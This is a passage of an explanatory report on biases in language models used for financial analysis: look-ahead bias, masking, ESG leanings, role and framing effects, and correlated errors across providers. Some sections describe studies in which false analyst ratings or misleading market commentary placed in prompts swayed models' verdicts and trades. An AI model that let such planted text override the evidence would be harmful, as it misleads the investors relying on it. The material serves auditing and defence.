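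Cao and colleagues looked for signs that the bias had influenced human analysts. After ChatGPT's release, analysts at US firms became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China, especially where bad news was concentrated in Chinese media. The researchers call this only suggestive because they don't know which analysts used ChatGPT. Analysts who cover Chinese companies can reduce the bias by putting local-language news in the prompt. Web search removed 78% of the difference in price forecasts, but providing selected articles worked better.

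### Remembering what happened next

Some of a model's apparent forecasts are drawn from its training data, which may include what happened to a share after the date in the question. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. It matters most in a back-test, in which an analyst checks a method by applying it to past events.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) cites a July 2020 headline reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. When asked whether this was good or bad for the share price, a model answered "good" with complete confidence. The shares rose 318% the next day. The model may have reasoned that a large loan helps a company, or its training data may have included reports of the surge, and its answer would be the same in either case.

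*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research in which much of the extra return from models' trading advice in back-tests disappeared once the researchers controlled for look-ahead and for survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or shrank. The 427 companies in the buy-or-sell test were all survivors, since each had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years. Training data that recorded their success could make a model more likely to recommend buying them. Data on technology's past gains could also explain part of the preference for that sector, but past gains are a weak reason to expect more.

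If the reported dates of the training data are right, look-ahead can't explain ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese companies, because both models were forecasting for a date about five or six months after their data ended. Analysts can guard against look-ahead in the same way, by testing a model only on events after its training data ends. However, this leaves a short test period, which has to start again with every new model.

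### What masking a name fixes and removes

Masking lets researchers use older events. They replace a company's name with a label such as "FIRM_1", and sometimes also remove numbers and reword the text. A model that can't tell which company it is reading about can't easily recall what happened to the shares. Masking also addresses company-specific bias, because the model can't favour a company it doesn't recognise.

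Masking removes names and numbers that help a reader understand a text. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is probably another sign of trouble at a struggling retailer, but it may be a sign of careful cost control at a very profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model has to give them the same score.

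To measure how much useful information masking removes, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read original and masked transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would fall. All the calls in the main test took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. The original transcripts still predicted downgrades over the next 12 months better than the masked ones. When the researchers kept one type of detail and masked the rest, numbers and the names of companies and people preserved much more of the useful information than place names did.

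About 41% of the information loss occurred because masking removed the evidence for a risk or led the model to rely on a different passage. The other 59% occurred because the model cited the same passage but judged it differently, as it might with a passage about layoffs.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the original transcripts predicted downgrades better before the model's training cutoff than after it, as they should if the model were using its memory of later events. They found no significant difference. Look-ahead bias could still matter more in other tasks, especially those involving famous share price movements such as Kodak's.

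A difference between the named and unnamed scores may reflect both prejudice and relevant knowledge about the company, so an analyst who always trusted the unnamed score could discard useful knowledge along with the prejudice. Masking can also fail to hide the company. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that models often work out names and dates from the rest of the text, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that models may still draw on memory in subtler ways after masking.

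A property fund that uses a model to rate landlords' reports could run each report with and without the landlord's name, keeping the financial figures in both. If the scores match, the name probably made little difference. Otherwise, a person can read the model's stated reasons and decide whether it used a relevant fact or just the landlord's reputation.

### Whether party politics changes a company's rating

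None of these studies tested whether a model's party-political leaning changes its ratings of companies. There seems to be no published direct test for oil producers, arms makers or companies tied to politicians. The claim that a left-leaning model will rate such companies lower is therefore a plausible guess.

In the test by Lee, Seo and colleagues, energy was among the three most favoured of 11 sectors for all six models. Most large US energy companies produce or process oil and gas, so the result gives little support to the idea that a strong bias against fossil fuels shapes the models' preferences. This evidence is only indirect, because the study did not measure the models' politics and the arguments about energy companies may have been unusually strong.

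A direct test could give models two prompts with the same financial accounts for an invented company, one saying that its chief executive donates to Republicans and the other that she donates to Democrats. Another pair could describe the company's product as missile parts in one prompt and aircraft parts in the other, with the same orders and profit margins. If models rated the company differently within a pair, and the difference was larger in models with a stronger political lean, politics would be a reasonable explanation.

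The closest existing evidence concerns environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing, which takes account of matters such as a company's emissions and treatment of workers. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from two surveys of human investors:

| Question | Human investors | Average of the models |
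|---|---|---|
| How much environmental and social matters affect a company's value (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Expected performance of companies with good records (−2 to +2) | +0.57 | +1.19 |
| Expected performance of companies with poor records (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Expected yearly return on an ESG portfolio | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Expected yearly return on the whole US market | 7.1% | 6.8% |

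Fund managers answered the first three questions, and private investors answered the last two. The models were more favourable to ESG on every question, though on average they expected an ESG portfolio to do slightly worse than the market. The provider's country made little difference.

A preference for ESG does not necessarily reflect support for a party, although ESG is a political issue in the United States. A model could have learned from company reports and financial news that emissions affect profits. The preference also seems to be weakening. Asked to rank six influences on a company's long-term value, fund managers put environmental and social performance last, with an average rank of 5.01. GPT-5 (5.23) and Claude Sonnet 4 (6.00) ranked it even lower, while older OpenAI models had ranked it higher.

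Li and Yu also found a link between analysts' use of AI and their published recommendations. They used a program that detects AI-written text to find 59 analysts who had used AI in at least one report. The companies these analysts recommended buying had an average ESG score of 4.17 before the first such report and 4.52 after it. The analysts also became more optimistic than their peers about companies with high scores. But the detector found AI-written text in only 105 of 32,516 reports. The analysts also chose when to start using AI, so another change at the same time, such as a new employer policy on sustainability, could have affected both their use of AI and their recommendations.

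## How wording, roles and analyst ratings change a financial verdict

Experiments show that what an analyst puts in a prompt can change a model's verdict on identical facts, sometimes by enough to turn a "buy" into a "hold" or a "sell". For example, the analyst might tell the model to act as a cautious investor, leave a broker's rating at the top of a report, or write that 6% of a landlord's flats are empty instead of that 94% are let.

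### Roles and a score meant to reflect evidence alone

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that S&P 500 companies filed with the US market regulator between 2013 and 2024. For each filing, a model produced two scores from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The prompt instructed the model to base the evidence score only on the supplied passages, as a neutral analyst would read them, and not on the user. The personalised score could take the investor's aims into account.

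The filings were long, so software picked the eight passages that best matched a search query. A role could therefore affect the evidence score in two ways. If the model was acting as a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, the query might bring up gloomier passages. The model might also read the same passages more harshly. The researchers used three conditions to separate these effects:

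| Condition | How the software chose passages | Where the investor's outlook appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based search | With a query written for the role | In the model's role, such as "You are an activist short-seller" |
| Neutral search | With one neutral query, so every role got the same passages | In the model's role |
| User profile | With the same neutral query | In a note about the user, while the model acted as a neutral analyst |

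With role-based search, the roles moved the evidence score by 0.20 on average. With neutral search, 69% of that shift survived, so most of it came from reading the same passages differently. The sizes of the shifts for DeepSeek V3.1, a fairly typical model in this test, were:

| Role | Role-based search | Neutral search | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Risk manager | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
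| Investor who only buys ("long-only") | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Environmental and social investor | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The average shift ranged from 0.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the share that remained after neutral search ranged from 44% to 89%. Larger models did not reliably shift less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted by 0.30 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b by 0.14.

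The average of 0.20 covers only the four roles in the table, out of nine that the researchers tested. Most models hardly changed their scores when they acted as an everyday investor or a momentum trader, so 0.20 overstates the effect of a typical role. The average can also hide large shifts. Gemma 4 31B's evidence score rose by 0.30 when it acted as a credit analyst, and by 0.17 when it did so with identical passages, although its average suggests that roles barely affect it. A bank that chose this model for its stability could be badly misled when using it to assess borrowers.

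The evidence score changed with the role, even though the prompt had ruled that out. These shifts don't show which score was right, because the neutral score is only a reference point. A short seller who spots a hidden liability may be closer to the truth.

### One Coca-Cola filing

The gap between the long-only investor and the short seller was largest for a Coca-Cola quarterly report from October 2023. The company disclosed $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but also a tax dispute that could cost it $5.6 billion. When the search depended on the role, the two roles' evidence scores were 1.20 points apart. When both roles received identical passages, the model gave a score of +0.20 and recommended buying as a long-only investor, but gave −0.30 and recommended selling as a short seller.

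The model's failure was that its evidence scores differed. The opposite recommendations are less concerning because the researchers had allowed the recommendation to suit the investor. Unusually, the choice of passages accounted for more than half of the gap for this filing. When the model instead acted as a neutral analyst and received the investor's outlook as a user profile, its evidence scores stayed between +0.10 and +0.20, and it recommended holding the shares.

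### What two remedies achieved

Moving the investor's outlook from the model's role to a user profile reduced the short-seller shift by 51% to 87%, depending on the model, with a median of 73%. Milder wording may explain some of this reduction, since the role instructions were to look for accounting problems and hidden liabilities, while the profile described a user who gave weight to debt and bad news. Even so, an analyst can easily make the change by writing "the client wants to avoid large losses" instead of "you are a risk manager".

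Asaad and colleagues also recommend asking a model for two separate scores, one for the evidence and one personalised to the user. They tested this by measuring leakage, the share of a user profile's total effect that ends up in the evidence score. If a profile lowers the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalised score by 0.45, leakage is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Average leakage ranged from 5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 37% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B. This remedy has weaker support because the main experiment always asked for both scores. Low leakage shows that a model kept the two apart, but not how far a single score would have moved.

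Neither remedy removed the effect completely. With DeepSeek V3.1, the remaining shift was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. An analyst who tests a prompt only on Apple and Microsoft could therefore underestimate the problem for a small property company.

The roles affected the level of the scores more than the order of the companies. For eight of the nine roles, companies whose filings had evidence scores in the top fifth clearly outperformed those in the bottom fifth over the next year, although the models may have learned some of those returns in training. The choice of role should therefore matter less to an analyst who uses the same role for every company and relies only on the ranking than to one who buys whenever a score passes a fixed level.

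### Whether the result applies to commercial models

All twelve models are freely downloadable, so the results apply to closed models such as Claude and the main GPT and Gemini models only by inference. The inference is reasonable because they include open models from OpenAI and Google, and the effect appeared in all five model families. But the average shift differed twentyfold between models, so the size of the effect in a closed model can't be predicted from these results.

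Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o mini rate companies' earnings calls from −1 to +1. They used two prompts that were identical except that one included a sentence stating that the score would later help to predict share returns. This sentence gave no information about the call, but it changed the scores. The scores produced with it predicted returns better than the other scores for months before October 2023, when the model's knowledge ended, but no better for later months.

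The researchers conclude that the model adjusted its scores to suit the stated purpose, using patterns it had learned in training. An analyst who wants a plain reading of a document should therefore not tell the model what the score is for. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) found that adding a realistic role, region or identity to the prompt also changed how 22 models judged whether the same financial claim was true.

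### How far models follow an analyst's rating

The evidence in a prompt can also contain an opinion, because many brokers' reports open with a recommendation. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested the influence of these recommendations with 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance. Each opened with a rating of bullish (expecting the shares to do well), neutral or bearish (expecting them to do badly). The researchers gave models the original report, a version without the opening sentence, or a version with a random false rating in place of the real one, then asked the models for their own rating.

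The table shows the four closed models, together with the models that followed the false rating least and most often:

| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Followed a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% |
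| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |

The increase in agreement with the analyst when the rating was present is a better measure of the rating's influence than the level of agreement without it. For the closed models, that increase was between 6 and 11 percentage points. High agreement without the rating isn't a sign of undue influence, because the rest of the report still contained the analyst's arguments. Also, 72% of the ratings were bullish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would have agreed 72% of the time.

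The false ratings had a much larger effect. On average, the 19 models in the results matched the false rating about 38% of the time, though some of those matches would have happened by chance. With the rating removed, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, and a random false rating would match about half of those answers, or 6% of the total. With the false rating included, GPT-5.1 matched it 33.5% of the time, so one false sentence seems to have changed roughly a quarter of its verdicts on reports of about 4,000 tokens.

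### When following an expert is reasonable

An analyst who has covered a company for years may know things that are not in the report, so a model that ignored the rating would waste information. How much weight the rating deserves depends on how well it separates good shares from bad ones. Suppose 30% of shares do well, and an analyst calls 80% of those bullish but also calls 70% of the others bullish. The chance that a bullish share does well is then:

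(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.73 = 33%

The rating raises the chance only from 30% to 33%, too little to outweigh clear evidence in the accounts. A bearish rating could deserve much more weight, because only 26 of the 8,868 reports had one and analysts have a reason to avoid giving one when their employers want the company's banking business.

Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against later share returns. They classed 30% of the outcomes as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, and always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, so the ratings were a poor reason for a model to change its verdict.

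Removing the analyst ratings raised the four closed models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers also removed every sentence containing a strongly opinionated word, those models reached 34% to 36%, still below the 40% they would have scored by always answering "neutral". Several small open models lost about six points of accuracy without the ratings. Hiding an analyst's rating from a model makes its verdict more independent, but may not make it more accurate.

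Following a false rating is harder to defend, because the analyst's real opinion was in the rest of the report. A neutral rating can still fit a favourable report, since a good company's shares can be too expensive. A bearish rating on an enthusiastic report is more likely to be a mistake, and the model's most useful response would be to point out the conflict. An analyst can ask the model for a verdict before showing it the rating, then show it the rating and ask what might explain any difference.

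### Positive and negative descriptions of the same figures

A prompt can influence the verdict even if it contains no role or opinion. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested for framing effects in *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026). A framing effect occurs when a verdict changes because the same facts are stated positively or negatively. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten scenarios such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance. One pair of prompts described the same annual figures as either 77% of clients retained or 23% lost, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

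Framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgements of client retention and of drawdown, which is the fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a low. The researchers compared four remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to avoid bias | No significant reduction |
| Defining framing bias in the prompt | No significant reduction |
| Using a separate model to detect and rewrite biased prompts | A reduction in most tests, depending on the scenario and the level of reasoning |
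| Having a person include both the positive and the negative description | The largest reduction |

Plain instructions failed, which fits the earlier finding that asking models to avoid bias did not stop them from favouring the same few shares. Including both descriptions worked partly because it made the two prompts almost the same. If each prompt states that 77% of clients stayed and 23% left, the answers should be similar. This makes the verdict more consistent but doesn't show that it is correct. Still, an analyst who prepares the same kind of report every month can put both descriptions in a template.

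The CFA Institute study tested models from a single provider, so the size of the effect could be quite different with Claude or Gemini. It also used hypothetical information, while real documents may already contain both descriptions, or enough other detail to make one phrase matter less.

### An audit of 100 reports

A firm can use paired prompts to measure how wording affects its own work. Suppose the property fund has a model score each of 100 landlords' reports twice, from −1 to +1. One prompt gives the share of flats that are let, the other gives the share that are empty, and the two are otherwise identical. For each report, the fund subtracts the score under the negative wording from the score under the positive wording.

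Suppose the mean difference is 0.06 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.20. The standard error of the mean is:

0.20 / √100 = 0.02

The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.02 to 0.10. Zero is outside the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the average shift. The interval would be too narrow if the reports came from only a few landlords, because similar reports don't provide 100 separate pieces of evidence. If the fund tested 20 changes of wording, it should expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance alone.

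Whether a shift of 0.06 matters depends on how the fund uses the scores. Suppose it buys at +0.20 or above, sells at −0.20 or below, and otherwise holds:

| Report | Negative wording | Positive wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.45 | +0.51 | Buy with either wording |
| B | +0.17 | +0.23 | Changes from hold to buy |
| C | +0.02 | +0.08 | Hold with either wording |
| D | −0.23 | −0.17 | Changes from sell to hold |

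A shift in a score changes the decision only if the score is close enough to a cut-off to cross it. If the 100 scores were spread evenly between −0.50 and +0.50 and every score rose by 0.06, about six reports would change from hold to buy and six from sell to hold. A role that lowered every score by 0.20, the average shift in the study by Asaad and colleagues, would change about 40 decisions.

However, individual scores do not all move by the average. If the changes are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.20, the positive wording would lower the scores of about 38 of the 100 reports. At the buying cut-off, about 11 reports would become buys and about five would stop being buys. The net gain is still about six buys, but the wording would change about 16 decisions.

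Some of those changes may be random variation between runs. To check, the fund should also send the same prompt twice for each report. If the differences between the two runs average zero but have a standard deviation close to 0.20, the wording has a small, steady effect and most of the individual changes are due to chance. Averaging several runs per report would then make decisions more stable but wouldn't remove the shift of 0.06. To deal with that shift, the fund could include both descriptions in its prompt and have a person review any report whose score is close to a cut-off.

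### Averaging the answers of several providers

CFA Institute also advises firms to compare models from different providers. This works well if the models err in different directions, but not if they share a bias. Suppose the correct score for a landlord's report is +0.16, so the fund should hold. Three models with biases of +0.08, +0.05 and −0.01 give it scores of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.15. Their average bias is:

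(0.08 + 0.05 − 0.01) / 3 = +0.04

The average score is therefore 0.20, just enough to buy, and a majority vote also favours buying. Only the model with the lowest score gives the right answer, and the fund can't identify it without knowing the correct score. The differences between the models cancel out in the average, but the shared bias of 0.04 remains.

Models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different providers.

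Part of that overlap in errors may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common, and if the official answer is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the correct one. But an analyst also faces the first problem when a company's report contains a tempting but misleading figure.

Shared errors are also common in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. This would affect people too, so it probably can't explain the whole gap, although the human figures come from different research.

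### How much a second or third model adds

If errors are correlated, adding models soon stops helping. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for N models whose errors have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but ρσ² does not. The researchers had seven models trade in 64 invented scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent trend, and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared what was left. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and no number of models could bring the average below 0.010. Putting those two figures into the formula gives:

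| Number of models | Variance if the models were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than models from different providers, although with only 21 pairs the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The remaining correlation between the models' trades was not necessarily error, because several models may have sensibly responded to the same trend or the same analyst's view.

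Misleading information can push several models the same way. Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded while reading the same commentary. With neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards the share's underlying value. The researchers then used the commentary to claim that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high and to tell the models to trade on a lower figure. Only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's still moved the price towards the underlying value. An analyst who pastes the same mistaken broker's note into three providers' models may get three mistaken verdicts that seem to confirm one another.

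Evidence from live share recommendations shows even closer agreement. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three recommended buying or selling the same share in a calm market, they unanimously said "buy" 97.0% of the time. After a market fall, they still did so 95.6% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so by a standard formula the three models were worth about one independent vote:

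3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if the models had been equally accurate but independent.

These figures probably overstate the agreement, because Zhang did not count "hold" as a recommendation and so left out disagreements where, for example, Claude's rating was "buy" and DeepSeek's was "hold". DeepSeek also recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, compared with 1.8% for Claude. Models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together whatever their reasons, so a shared tendency to recommend buying these shares during one nine-month period doesn't show that the models analysed the companies in the same way.

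Voting can produce a worse result than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select that answer. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. Weighting the votes differently may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided the equivalent of only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on tests of language understanding, and that no weighting scheme could overcome this.

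Comparing providers is still useful for finding reports that a person should read. If one model scores a landlord at +0.50 and another at −0.10, at least one score is wrong. Agreement is less informative, so a firm also needs a check that doesn't depend on a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends combining models from several providers with fixed calculations, because correlated errors can turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". For the property fund, the calculation could use a landlord's debt and rental income.

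The fund should also run its paired audit separately on each provider's model, because comparing the models with one another can miss a bias they share. If all three score landlords 0.06 higher when the prompt states how many flats are let, comparing their answers to that prompt won't reveal the shift. The audit will, because it compares each model's scores with and without that statement.
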